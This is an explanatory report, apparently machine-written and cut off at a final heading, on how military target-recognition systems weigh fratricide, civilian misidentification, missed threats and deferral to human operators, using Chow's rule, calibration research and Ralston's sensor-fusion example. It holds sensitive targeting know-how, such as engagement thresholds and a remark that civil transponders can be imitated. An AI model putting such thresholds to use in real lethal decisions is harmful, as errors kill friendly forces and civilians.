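# Setting the costs of fratricide, civilian misidentification, missed threats and delay in military abstention rules

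## The decision an abstention rule makes

An abstention rule determines when an automatic target recognition system declines to identify a contact, which is an object that a sensor has detected but nobody has yet identified. The system can make a declaration that the contact is hostile, friendly or civilian, or it can abstain because its evidence is too weak for the stakes. An abstention that hands the decision to a human operator is a deferral. Whoever writes the rule needs a number for how bad each kind of wrong decision would be, and another for the burden of bringing in the operator.

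Wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire both kill people. Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the Gulf War of 1991, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress. The Office also warned that if the rules for shooting become strict enough, the enemy may kill more people than the safeguards save.

### Identifying a contact

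The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the American doctrine for air and missile defense, defines combat identification roughly as characterizing a detected object well enough to support a decision about engaging it. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records that the doctrine's 2023 reissue changed one verb in that definition. The evidence for an identification comes from several sources, each inconclusive for a different reason.

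The best-known source is the transponder query, or identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator sends a coded radio signal toward the contact, and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back a valid reply. American forces relied on an encrypted version called Mode 4 from the 1960s. According to RTX, which makes the equipment, the order to convert every system to its successor, Mode 5, dates from June 2020. Mode 5 has better cryptography, but what a reply or silence shows has not changed since 1993. A valid reply is good evidence that the contact is friendly, but silence is poor evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly transponder may be broken and a neutral aircraft may carry none. Crews also switch theirs off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they did so over Vietnam because they feared a reply would give them away. Civil airliners carry transponders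 that report a flight number and altitude without encryption, so an attacker could imitate one.

Radar signatures can be measured without the contact's cooperation. The spinning blades inside a jet engine shift the frequency of a radar echo in a pattern characteristic of that engine. But different aircraft can share an engine, as the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport do. Knowing the type of aircraft also doesn't establish which country it belongs to. *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015) gives a worked example in which a neutral country in the area of operations flies 24 F-16s, a type that many air forces own.

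Defenders can also judge an aircraft by its behavior, comparing its flight profile (speed, altitude, turn rate and point of origin) with the airspace rules. Under American doctrine, they may presume that an aircraft keeping to its assigned corridor and altitude is friendly, and that one breaking the rules is hostile if nothing else identifies it. They may also extend one aircraft's label to others in its formation, which is informally called "guilt by association". This practice causes errors when a friendly fighter is chasing an enemy.

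Visual sighting is the oldest identification method and is still fallible. The Russian Su-27 resembles the American F-14 when seen head-on, and many missiles have ranges well beyond the distance at which anyone could tell the two apart by eye.

Data links let one unit use another's observations. An airborne radar that tracks an aircraft taking off from an enemy airfield can pass the identification to a missile battery hundreds of kilometers away. If the aircraft then flies behind a mountain, the radar may lose it, and the next echo could come from something else. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) describes a worse case, in which the tracks (recorded paths) of a hostile and a civilian aircraft pass so close together that the radar cannot determine which is which after they separate. The earlier identification was sound, but it may now be attached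 to the wrong aircraft, and an operator who missed the crossing has no reason to doubt it.

### From evidence to a probability

To combine all this, a recognition system first ties each sensor report to an existing track, or opens a new one if none fits, and then computes how probable each identity is. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (2018) sets out the first step. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj describe a recent system they built in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026). It uses a contact's position, velocity, acceleration, turn rate and radar cross-section (how large it appears to radar) over a short stretch of flight. Several classifiers each give probabilities across eight types of target, including fighters, bombers and airliners. The system merges the results and updates them as more flight data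 arrives. Where the classifiers conflict, it shifts belief to a group of possible types instead of picking one. It identified the right type 88% of the time on a dataset the team generated because no public one exists.

Three terms describe how evidence becomes a probability, and a small example with invented numbers covers them all. Suppose a missile battery expects nine friendly aircraft for every hostile one. That ratio of 9 to 1, fixed before anyone consults a sensor, is the prior odds. The battery queries a contact and gets no reply. Assume that hostile aircraft never produce a valid reply, and that friendly ones fail to reply one time in ten. Silence is then ten times more probable from a hostile contact than from a friendly one, and ten is the likelihood ratio. Dividing it by the prior odds gives the new odds that the contact is hostile:

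odds of hostile to friendly = likelihood ratio ÷ prior odds = 10 ÷ 9

Odds of 10 to 9 are a probability of 10/19, or about 0.53. This is the posterior probability, the probability that the contact is hostile given its silence. Counting contacts gives the same answer. Of 1,000 contacts, 900 are friendly and 90 of those stay silent, while all 100 hostile ones do, so 100 of the 190 silent contacts are hostile. Even with a transponder system that works nine times in ten, a silent contact is only slightly more likely to be hostile than friendly.

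The posterior was low mainly because the battery expected far more friends than enemies. Had it expected equal numbers, the same silence would have given a posterior of 0.91. The Office of Technology Assessment made this point about wars in which one side dominates the air. Most aircraft in the sky are then that side's own, so even a small rate of mistaking friends for enemies can mean it loses as many aircraft to its own fire as to the enemy's.

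A second sensor helps. Suppose a radar-signature method is wrong one time in ten for both friends and enemies. It clears 81 of the 90 silent friends and flags 90 of the 100 enemies, so 90 of the 99 contacts that fail both tests are hostile, and the posterior rises to 0.91. The Office used the same arithmetic: two checks that each fail on 10% of friends will together fail on 1%, provided the failures are independent. They may not be, because battle damage can knock out a transponder and alter the radar signature of the same aircraft. In that case, 0.91 is too high.

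The same calculation applies when civilians are included. If 50 airliners are added to the 1,000 contacts, all 50 will be silent because none can answer an encrypted military query. The posterior probability that a silent contact is hostile then falls from 0.53 to 100/240, or 0.42. Silence is evidence that a contact is not a friend, but airliners and hostile bombers are both silent, so the battery needs the civil transponder, the flight profile or visual identification to tell them apart.

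Any method that spreads probability over a fixed list of identities has a further problem. The probabilities must sum to one, so a contact of a kind that nobody listed still gets a confident label. Farrell gives the example of a patient who sees two doctors. The first gives a 99% chance of migraine and a 1% chance of stroke, and the second gives a 99% chance of allergies and a 1% chance of stroke. The usual rules for combining evidence conclude that it is certainly a stroke, because each doctor excluded the other's main diagnosis. Farrell's preferred method, the transferable belief model, leaves 99.99% of the belief on "something else". The posterior used in an abstention rule can therefore be high even when the evidence fits nothing on the list.

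### Three states, three actions

The contact is hostile, friendly or civilian, and the defenders can engage, hold fire, or have the system defer to an operator. That makes nine combinations of state and action. This report uses the convention that the right action in each state has zero cost.

| True state | Engage | Hold fire | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Correct: the threat comes under fire. No error cost | Missed threat: nobody engages a hostile contact. Cost C_M | The operator decides, perhaps too late or wrongly. Cost d |
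| Friendly | Fratricide: firing on one's own or allied forces. Cost C_F | Correct. No error cost | The operator decides, and may still fire. Cost d |
| Civilian | Civilian misidentification: firing on a civilian object taken for a hostile one. Cost C_C | Correct. No error cost | The operator decides, and may still fire. Cost d |

C_F, C_C and C_M measure the harm from errors that have occurred, whereas the deferral cost d is an expected loss that combines the harm from delay with the harm from the operator's own errors, each weighted by its probability. Most of the harm from delay occurs when the contact is hostile, so the three entries in the last column are not really equal. A single d averages over them, which is a reasonable start because nobody knows which row applies at the moment of deferral.

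"Unknown" has no row because it describes what the defenders know rather than what the contact is, although American doctrine uses it as a label for tracks alongside friendly, hostile and neutral. In *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events*, friend, neutral and hostile each normally trigger a preprogrammed response, but unknown has no ready response, and responding to it carries high risk. In the paper's F-16 example, one method for turning partial beliefs into probabilities puts all four labels above the threshold, and the system defers by displaying all four to a human operator.

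The cost entries are still needed when a recognition system is highly accurate, because accuracy counts every error the same, whichever cell it falls in. In the earlier example of 900 friendly and 100 hostile contacts, two systems could each misclassify 40 contacts and so both be 96% accurate. One declares 40 friendly aircraft hostile, so defenders acting on it would engage all 100 attackers and 40 of their own aircraft. The other declares 40 hostile aircraft friendly, so defenders would spare all their own aircraft but let 40 attackers through. A system that called every contact friendly would still be 90% accurate, although it would stop no attackers.

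Which of the two is preferable depends on what the attackers can reach. During hostilities, the defenders of an American carrier assume that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it shows that it is friendly, or at least harmless, because a single attacker could disable the ship. In NATO's Cold War plans, fighters defending a wide area assumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until positive evidence showed otherwise, because an intruder who slipped past them would meet further layers of defense. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that shooting down a friend is equally bad in both settings. In the table's terms, C_F is the same and C_M differs, which reverses the rule without any change in the sensors.

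In their doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff already tell commanders to weigh confidence in an identification against the risk of getting it wrong, though they attach no numbers to this trade. Their example is a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles that may carry weapons of mass destruction, in which a commander may have to accept weaker identification and more friendly fire to keep any from getting through.

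A system that must either engage or hold fire needs only the relative sizes of the three error costs, so multiplying them all by ten changes none of its choices. For the silent contact, which has a posterior probability of 0.53 of being hostile, and leaving civilians aside, firing has an expected loss of 0.47 × C_F and holding fire has one of 0.53 × C_M. The system picks the smaller. If it may also defer, it needs the cost of deferring, d, which can't be derived from C_F and C_M. If d were zero, the system would defer on every contact about which it had any doubt. It would never defer if d were larger than the expected loss of the best available guess for even the most doubtful contact. Useful rules lie between these extremes, and C. K. Chow's formula uses the costs to calculate the threshold for deferring.

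### Identification and the authority to fire

Identifying a contact as hostile does not by itself authorize anyone to shoot at it. American doctrine divides the authority into three parts. Identification authority is the power to label a contact hostile. Commit authority lets a unit prepare, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept or tracking the contact with a missile battery. Engagement authority is the power to permit the attack, and a commander may keep it at a high level to prevent escalation while delegating the other two. Even a unit that holds both commit and engagement authority decides separately whether to attack.

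A force may have practical or legal reasons not to fire on a contact. The contact may be out of range, or a nearer one may be more dangerous. The rules of engagement, the orders that specify when forces may fire, may also forbid it, as in the 1991 war, when Patriot batteries were under a standing order not to fire at aircraft. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*, a recent American counter-drone handbook treats automation as a way to handle routine tasks, and also makes autonomy subject to rules of engagement, civilian risk and legal accountability.

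Some systems identify contacts without a person involved. Patriot batteries, aircraft carriers and ships with the Aegis combat system have an automatic identification function, which saves work when the sky is crowded. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say its mistakes can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, and protection for a mislabeled enemy. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) advises "great caution" with autonomous identification in defensive operations.

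A hostile declaration and a deferral can both end on a person's screen, but they require different work. After a declaration, the person with engagement authority receives a contact already labelled hostile and decides whether to attack it. After a deferral, the operator has to work out what the contact is in the time that remains. The "engage" column gives the cost of a declaration that somebody acts on, so if commanders caught one in three of the friendly aircraft that a system had wrongly declared hostile (an invented rate), each such declaration would have an expected cost of two-thirds of C_F, plus the cost of the time spent checking.

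## From a table of costs to a threshold

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, set out the standard rule for when a recognition system should abstain. For each declaration it could make, the system calculates the expected cost by multiplying the cost of each possible error by its probability and adding the results. It then makes the declaration with the lowest expected cost, unless abstaining has a lower one. Because the total cost is the sum over all contacts, choosing the action with the lowest expected cost for each contact also gives the lowest expected total.

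### One threshold when all errors cost the same

The simplest version of the rule treats every error as equally bad and needs three costs. Write c_e for the cost of a wrong declaration, c_c for the cost of a correct one (usually zero) and c_r for the cost of abstaining, which Chow called rejecting. If the system's best guess has a probability e of being wrong, declaring it has an expected cost of e × c_e + (1 − e) × c_c. Abstaining is cheaper when that sum is larger than c_r, which rearranges to:

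abstain when e > (c_r − c_c) ÷ (c_e − c_c)

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, give the same ratio. It is the cost of abstaining minus the cost of a correct declaration, divided by the cost of an error minus the cost of a correct declaration. If errors cost 1, abstaining costs 0.2 and correct declarations cost nothing, the system should declare only when its best guess is more than 80% likely to be right. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, use these numbers to point out that the exact probability doesn't matter once it is above 80%. The system should declare whether its guess is 88% or 96% likely to be right.

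When there are only two possible identities, the better guess is wrong at most half the time, so a system has no reason to abstain if abstaining costs more than half as much as an error.

### Two limits when the costs differ

Fratricide and a missed threat rarely cost the same, so one threshold won't do. Leave civilians aside for now, and let p be the probability that the contact is hostile, which makes 1 − p the probability that it is friendly. The three actions have these expected losses:

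- engage: (1 − p) × C_F
- hold fire: p × C_M
- defer: d

Engaging costs no more than deferring when (1 − p) × C_F is at most d, and holding fire costs no more than deferring when p × C_M is at most d. Solving each for p gives the rule:

- engage when p ≥ 1 − d/C_F
- hold fire when p ≤ d/C_M
- defer in between

Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, also derives these limits from a special case of a more general table of costs.

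C_M does not appear in the limit for engaging. As long as the system still defers for some range of p, a commander who raises C_M out of concern about missed threats will not make it fire at a lower p. Instead, the system will hold fire less often and send more contacts to the operator. C_M can still affect firing indirectly, because d includes the harm done by hostile contacts that get through while the operator is deciding.

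The range for deferring exists only if the lower limit is below the upper one, so d/C_M must be less than 1 − d/C_F. That rearranges to a condition that Hu credits to earlier work by Pietraszek:

d < C_F × C_M ÷ (C_F + C_M)

The right-hand side is the expected loss at p = C_F ÷ (C_F + C_M), where engaging and holding fire are equally bad. This is the highest expected loss for any contact when the system decides without help. If the cost of deferring is higher than this, the system never defers, and that value of p becomes the single threshold for firing.

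If a fratricide is five times as bad as a missed threat, with invented costs of C_F = 100 and C_M = 20, deferral can be worthwhile only if its cost is at most 2,000 ÷ 120, or about 16.7.

| Deferral cost d (invented) | Hold fire up to p = | Engage from p = | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.99 | Between 0.05 and 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.95 | Between 0.25 and 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Between 0.50 and 0.90 |
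| 15 | 0.75 | 0.85 | Between 0.75 and 0.85 |
| Above 16.7 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Never |

As d rises, the limit for holding fire moves five times as fast as the limit for engaging, because C_F is five times C_M. When d goes from 1 to 10, the system starts holding fire on contacts with p between 0.05 and 0.50 instead of deferring. It also starts engaging contacts with p between 0.90 and 0.99, up to one in ten of which may be friendly.

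The silent contact from the earlier battery example had a posterior of 0.53. At d = 10, the expected loss is 47 for engaging it, 10.5 for holding fire and 10 for deferring, so the system defers by a narrow margin. Once the contact has also failed the radar-signature test, its posterior rises to 0.91, the expected loss from engaging falls to 9.1, and the system fires. At d = 1, it would defer in both cases.

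Operators may not have time for every contact the rule sends them. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that under a fixed limit on reviews, the total cost is lowest when people review the cases where deferring saves the most. These are not necessarily the cases closest to fifty-fifty. At d = 10, deferring on the contact at 0.53 saves 0.5. For a contact at 0.80, holding fire has the lowest expected loss without an operator, at 16, so deferring saves 6. The saving is largest at 0.83.

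As with the error costs alone, only ratios matter once d is included. Whoever sets the costs has to say how many missed threats are as bad as one fratricide and how many deferrals are as bad as one missed threat, but doesn't have to value a lost aircraft in dollars or any other absolute unit. Hu also shows that costs can't always be recovered from a system's behavior. A full table for two identities has six costs (two for correct decisions, two for errors and two for deferrals), but they determine only two limits, so very different tables can lead to the same decisions.

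#### When deferring costs more on some contacts than on others

Yu and colleagues calculate the cost of a review as a fixed amount for the reviewer's time plus the reviewer's error rate multiplied by the cost of the resulting error. Their formula offers one way to split the single d into separate costs for hostile and friendly contacts. If an operator is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of contact, the invented costs add 5 to the cost of deferring on a friendly contact and 1 to the cost of deferring on a hostile one. If delay adds another 14 for a hostile contact and nothing for a friendly one, deferring costs 15 on a hostile contact and 5 on a friendly one.

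Hu's general formulas turn these into limits on the odds of hostile to friendly:

- engage when the odds are at least (100 − 5) ÷ 15, which is p ≥ 0.86
- hold fire when the odds are at most 5 ÷ (20 − 15), which is p ≤ 0.50

With a single d of 10, the system would engage from 0.90. It now engages from a lower threshold because most contacts near that limit are hostile, and the cost assigned to waiting is high for hostile contacts.

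Deferral may also not be worthwhile even when it costs less than either kind of error. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, tried seven invented sets of costs on a dataset for diagnosing diabetes. In four of them, a deferral cost 12.5 and the two kinds of error cost 25 and 50, yet no case was worth deferring. Those four sets also gave rewards of between 25 and 400 for correct answers, and a deferred case earned none. A table that gives every correct action a cost of zero has no separate place for such rewards. If deferring would lose a benefit of prompt interception, whoever sets d has to include that lost benefit in d.

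### Adding civilians

With three possible identities, engaging can go wrong in two ways, and its expected loss has a term for each. Consider a contact that is hostile with probability 0.92, friendly with probability 0.03 and civilian with probability 0.05. Keep the invented costs and set d = 10:

- engage: 0.03 × 100 + 0.05 × C_C = 3 + 0.05 × C_C
- hold fire: 0.92 × 20 = 18.4
- defer: 10

Holding fire has a higher expected loss than deferring, whatever the value of C_C. Engaging has the lowest expected loss when 3 + 0.05 × C_C is less than 10, so the system fires if C_C is below 140 and defers if it is above. If shooting down a civilian aircraft is rated as bad as fratricide (C_C = 100), the expected loss from engaging is 8 and the system fires. If it is rated twice as bad, the expected loss is 13 and the system defers to the operator. Without an operator to defer to, the system would fire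 whenever C_C was below 308.

A limit on the probability of "hostile" is no longer enough. With C_C at 200, two contacts that are each 92% likely to be hostile can lead to different decisions. If the other 8% is all "friendly", engaging has an expected loss of 8 and the system fires, but if it is all "civilian", the loss is 16 and the system defers. An operator's screen that showed only "92% hostile" would leave out how the other 8% is split between "friendly" and "civilian", which determines the decision here.

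Small probabilities of high-cost mistakes therefore need to be estimated as carefully as the largest probability. If the chance that the first contact was civilian were really 0.10, and the chance that it was hostile 0.87, the value of C_C at which the system stops firing would fall from 140 to 70. An error of five percentage points in the civilian probability would affect the choice between firing and deferring as much as a twofold disagreement about C_C.

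### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's proof that the rule is optimal assumes that the posterior probabilities are exactly right. Guan and colleagues call this impossible in practice, and Tortorella wrote that the rule is rarely applicable "as it is". Designers usually put estimated probabilities into the formula instead of the true ones, which *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* calls the plug-in rule.

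A small error in the battery's assumptions can change the decision about its contact with a posterior of 0.91. At d = 10, the system engages when the posterior is at least 0.90. The figure of 0.91 depends on the assumption that nine friendly aircraft would fail both tests. If battle damage raised that number to eleven, the true probability would be 0.89, and the system should have deferred. It should also have deferred if there were more than ten friendly aircraft for every hostile one, instead of the nine the battery expected.

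A small error in the estimated probability adds little expected loss on a single contact, even if it crosses a limit, because the actions on either side have almost the same expected loss near the limit. An error of any size doesn't matter if it leaves the estimate on the correct side. Large errors that cross a limit add the most expected loss. For example, if the system gives a contact a 0.95 probability of being hostile and the true figure is 0.70, firing has an expected loss of 30, while referring the contact to the operator would have had an expected loss of 10.

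A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the contacts it rates at 0.90 are hostile. An overconfident system rates them too high. Calibration is hardest to check where the limits are most extreme. At d = 1, the invented costs require a probability of 0.99 before firing. Suppose only 97% of the contacts rated at 0.99 are hostile. Firing on one then has an expected loss of 3, three times the cost of deferring. In a test on 100 such contacts, the system would still make at most one mistake about a fifth of the time, and so appear calibrated.

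#### Separate thresholds for each class

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, studied what happens to Chow's equal-cost rule when the probability estimates are wrong. They considered two overlapping classes and a classifier that overstates the probability of one and understates the probability of the other. A single threshold then accepts too many cases of the overstated class and rejects too many of the understated one. Changing that threshold cannot correct both errors, but using a higher threshold for the overstated class and a lower one for the understated class can.

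The same correction would work for a recognition system that is overconfident only when it rates contacts as likely to be hostile. If 90% of the contacts it rates at 0.95 are hostile, its designers can move the limit for engaging from 0.90 to 0.95 and leave the limit for holding fire unchanged.

Fumera and colleagues proved that for any share of rejected cases, some set of separate thresholds is at least as accurate as a single one. This guarantee is modest because the separate thresholds can all be set equal. They also tested the idea with two classifiers that sorted 10,944 pixels from aerial and radar images of English farmland into sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule with up to 20% of pixels rejected. But the team chose the thresholds on the same test pixels it used to measure accuracy, which favors the method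 with more thresholds to adjust, so the experiment is weaker support for separate thresholds than the argument for them.

In a more recent test with unequal costs, Yu and colleagues use a classifier to predict from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. They set the cost of missing a warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert review at 1. With these costs and a reviewer who is always right, a "safe" prediction should go to review when its chance of being wrong is above 0.01, and a "warm" prediction when its chance of being wrong is above 0.333.

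They compared Chow's rule, which used the classifier's own probabilities, with a second model trained to predict the classifier's errors. With a well-calibrated classifier, Chow's rule had a lower cost, 0.416 a day against 0.567 for the second model. The second model was slightly better at identifying errors, but it had to estimate risks near 0.01 from only 1,195 examples, and it sent more days to review. When the team substituted a deliberately overconfident classifier, Chow's rule cost 1.478 a day and the second model 0.566. Reviewing every day would have cost 1, so Chow's rule with the overconfident classifier was worse than making no automatic decisions.

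Most of the second model's advantage seems to come from correcting the probabilities. The model beat Chow's rule on six of 12 other classifiers, and so did a much simpler recalibration that adjusted the confidence of "safe" and "warm" predictions separately. The model and the recalibration did not clearly differ in average cost. This fits Fumera and colleagues' argument that the correction should depend on the class.

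#### What recalibration can and can't repair

Recalibrating before applying the limits is now a common precaution. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that query medical databases and withhold doubtful answers. The paper calls Chow's rule "only optimal for honest probabilities", so it calibrates the agents' confidence first.

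Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that many recalibration methods stretch or squeeze the whole scale of confidence without changing the order of the cases. If a system must defer on the 20% of cases it is least sure of, it will defer on the same cases after such a recalibration as before. In tests on a standard set of images, the most common recalibration method made the confidence figures more accurate but hardly improved the choice of which cases to defer. Averaging five separately trained networks improved that choice most, because it changed the order.

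Their result covers equal error costs and a fixed share of deferrals. Under a limit derived from costs, such as 0.90, rescaling helps because it can lower an overrated contact's score from 0.93 to 0.85, which sends the contact to the operator. But rescaling can't help if the system rates a particular friendly aircraft above most of the hostile ones, because any limit low enough to let it engage those hostile aircraft will also let it fire on the friendly one.

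Poor confidence estimates can also make a system defer too much. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) applied a fixed break-even threshold to language models sorting technical support requests. In seven set-ups, the threshold sent every request to a person, which prevented automatic errors but saved nobody any work. For four classifiers trained on the task, thresholds chosen on separate calibration data reduced the cost.

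Tortorella's method chooses thresholds from measured results, so it doesn't require the scores to be accurate probabilities. It counts how many cases of each class fall above and below every possible score, weights the counts by the costs and by how common each class is, and picks the two scores that give the best total. A missile battery could do the same with recorded contacts, but would have to redo the calculation whenever the expected ratio of friendly to hostile aircraft changed.

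Charoenphakdee and colleagues avoid estimating probabilities. For two classes, they train one classifier to judge whether p is above the upper limit and another to judge whether it is above the lower one. The costs are part of the training, so a commander who changed d would need new classifiers, whereas with estimated probabilities the commander would only need to recalculate the limits.

When nobody can agree on the costs, designers can limit deferral or error rates instead. Guan and colleagues cap the share of each class that a system may defer on, and some military methods cap how often a system may make a given mistake.

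#### Unfamiliar surroundings

All these corrections rely on past data resembling the contacts the system will meet. Rabanser and Papernot found that classifiers become "over-confidently wrong" as new data diverges from their training data. Yu and colleagues found the same when they applied their Columbia River classifier to ten other river stations. It was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, depending on the station, but Chow's rule sent only 8% to 36% of days to review because the classifier's confidence had not fallen in line with its accuracy.

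An enemy aircraft of a type missing from the system's list creates a similar problem. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026), a system using only a confidence score accepted, with high confidence, 388 images of aircraft from classes it had never learned. A method that also checked whether the evidence supported the chosen class rejected 375 of them. On images of birds it rejected 189 of 281, so the check is useful but can still miss many unknowns.

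Yu and colleagues' own safeguard measures how far each case lies from the training data. If a case is too far away, the safeguard sets the classifier's chance of being wrong to at least 50%. At the ten new stations, this sent every case to review. Reviewing every case had the lowest cost of any policy at eight of them, assuming the reviewer never made mistakes and had time for every case.

With the invented military costs, the effect of such a safeguard would depend on d. If the system treated every unfamiliar contact as equally likely to be hostile or friendly, it would defer on all of them as long as d was below 10. Above 10, holding fire would have the lowest expected cost, so the system would let every unfamiliar aircraft through, including any new type the enemy had just introduced.

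## Two published military methods: a cost table and a cap on errors

Ralston's *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (1999) applied a cost table to a whole suite of sensors instead of the one or two in the battery examples. Ralston worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, and wrote the paper for the military's Joint Theater Air and Missile Defense Organization. Researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology later argued that such costs are hard to quantify, and instead set limits on how often a system may make each mistake.

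### Ranking the evidence

The paper's example has four sources of identification, each with two or three possible outputs. The probabilities are arbitrary and describe no real equipment. Dividing the hostile column by the friendly column gives the likelihood ratio of each output.

| Source | Output | Probability if friendly | Probability if hostile | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transponder query | Valid reply | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
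| | No reply | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| Visual sighting | Friend | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| | Hostile | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| | Cannot tell | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Radar signature | Friend | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| | Hostile | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 |
| | Cannot tell | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.09 |
| Data network | Friend | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| | Hostile | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 |
| | No identification | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |

An inconclusive output can still be evidence. The data network has no identification for 75% of hostile contacts and 25% of friendly ones, so a blank has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of hostile, not far below the 4 for an explicit report of "hostile".

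The four sources can produce 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations of outputs. Ralston assumes that the sources err independently, so their ratios multiply. The strongest evidence of a hostile contact is no reply to the query and "hostile" from the other three sources, which gives a combined ratio of 2.25 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 270.

A complete rule specifies, for each of the 54 combinations, whether the system declares the contact hostile. There are more than 10^16 such rules, but ranking the combinations by likelihood ratio leaves only 55 rules worth considering. The most cautious never declares a contact hostile. The next does so only for the combination with the highest ratio, 270, and the one after that adds the combination with a ratio of 202.5. Each later rule adds the next combination in the ranking, until the last rule declares every contact hostile. Skipping a combination in favor of one lower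 in the ranking would mean declaring more friends hostile for each hostile contact caught. Sensor performance alone determines the 55 rules, while which one to use depends on the costs and the prior odds.

### Five labels and four thresholds

The paper's labels come from a system then in development for Aegis ships. They are, in order, "hostile", "unknown-assume enemy", "unknown evaluated", "unknown-assume friend" and "friend". Only "hostile" would normally lead straight to an attack, so the three unknown labels are different kinds of abstention. Each label has one cost if the contact is really friendly and another if it is hostile. In the example, declaring a friend hostile is the worst error, declaring a hostile contact friendly is less bad, and the unknown labels cost less than an outright mistake.

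Changing a contact's label from "assume enemy" to "hostile" adds to the cost if the contact is friendly and saves some if it is hostile. The two effects balance when the likelihood ratio equals this threshold:

threshold = prior odds × (extra cost of "hostile" on a friendly contact) ÷ (extra cost of "assume enemy" on a hostile contact)

Each extra cost is the difference between the costs of the two labels. Applying the formula to each successive pair of labels gives the remaining thresholds. With nine friendly aircraft for every hostile one, Ralston obtains thresholds of 81, 6.3, 1.8 and 0.9. The prior odds multiply each threshold by 9, so the cost differences behind the first threshold must also be in a ratio of 9 to 1.

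The invented costs from the earlier examples happen to give the same ratio. With C_F = 100 and d = 10, engaging a friend costs 90 more than deferring, and deferring on a hostile contact costs 10 more than engaging it. A likelihood ratio of 81 turns odds of 9 to 1 against "hostile" into 9 to 1 in favor, or a posterior of 0.90. Chow's rule gave the same threshold for engaging at d = 10.

| Label | Likelihood ratio | Share of friendly contacts | Share of hostile contacts |
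|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Above 81 | 0.06% | 12.8% |
| Unknown-assume enemy | 6.3 to 81 | 4.4% | 64.7% |
| Unknown evaluated | 1.8 to 6.3 | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Unknown-assume friend | 0.9 to 1.8 | 4.9% | 7.3% |
| Friend | Below 0.9 | 88.3% | 8.7% |

The system declares only about 13% of hostile contacts hostile, because two of the 54 combinations, at 270 and 202.5, are above 81. It labels most of the other hostile contacts "assume enemy". Out of 1,000 contacts, about 65 hostile and 40 friendly aircraft would get that label, and somebody would have to tell them apart.

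The third combination in the ranking has a ratio of 54, far below 202.5. The ratio of the cost differences could therefore be anywhere between 6 and 22.5 without changing which contacts the system declares hostile. Two commanders who disagreed about whether to set it at 9 or 15 would not need to resolve the disagreement, at least for these sensors and this mix of aircraft.

### When the cheapest rule never declares a contact hostile

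Ralston suggests that after several days of a successful air campaign, 99% of the aircraft in the sky might be friendly. The sensors and the costs stay the same, but the prior odds that an aircraft is friendly rise from 9 to 99, and the threshold for "hostile" rises to 99 × 9 = 891. The strongest evidence that the four sources can produce has a likelihood ratio of 270, so the rule with the lowest expected cost never declares a contact hostile. Even if an aircraft ignores the query and the other three sources indicate that it is hostile, the rule labels it only "assume enemy".

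At 99 friendly aircraft for every hostile one, even the strongest evidence makes a contact only 73% likely to be hostile, and the cost table requires 90% for a "hostile" label. With these sources, the lowest-cost rule never uses that label once friendly aircraft outnumber hostile ones by more than 30 to 1. In Iraq in 2003 there were about 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. To justify the label at those odds, the evidence would have to be 36,000 times as likely to come from a hostile contact as from a friendly one.

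Better evidence can make a hostile declaration possible again. Ralston adds three mediocre sources: whether the aircraft obeys the airspace rules, where it took off, and whether anyone has seen it do something hostile. If all seven sources are independent, the strongest combination has a ratio of 9,900, well above 891 but below 36,000. The extra sources also reduce mistakes. When the system declares half of all hostile contacts hostile, it wrongly declares about 1% of friends hostile with four sources and about 0.2% with seven.

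The result depends heavily on the sources being independent. Ralston acknowledges that a data network may be passing on an earlier visual sighting. If the network's "hostile" report only repeated the visual observer's, its factor of 4 would count the same evidence twice. Without that factor, the strongest combination falls from 270 to 67.5, which is below the threshold even at 9 to 1.

### What the cost table leaves out

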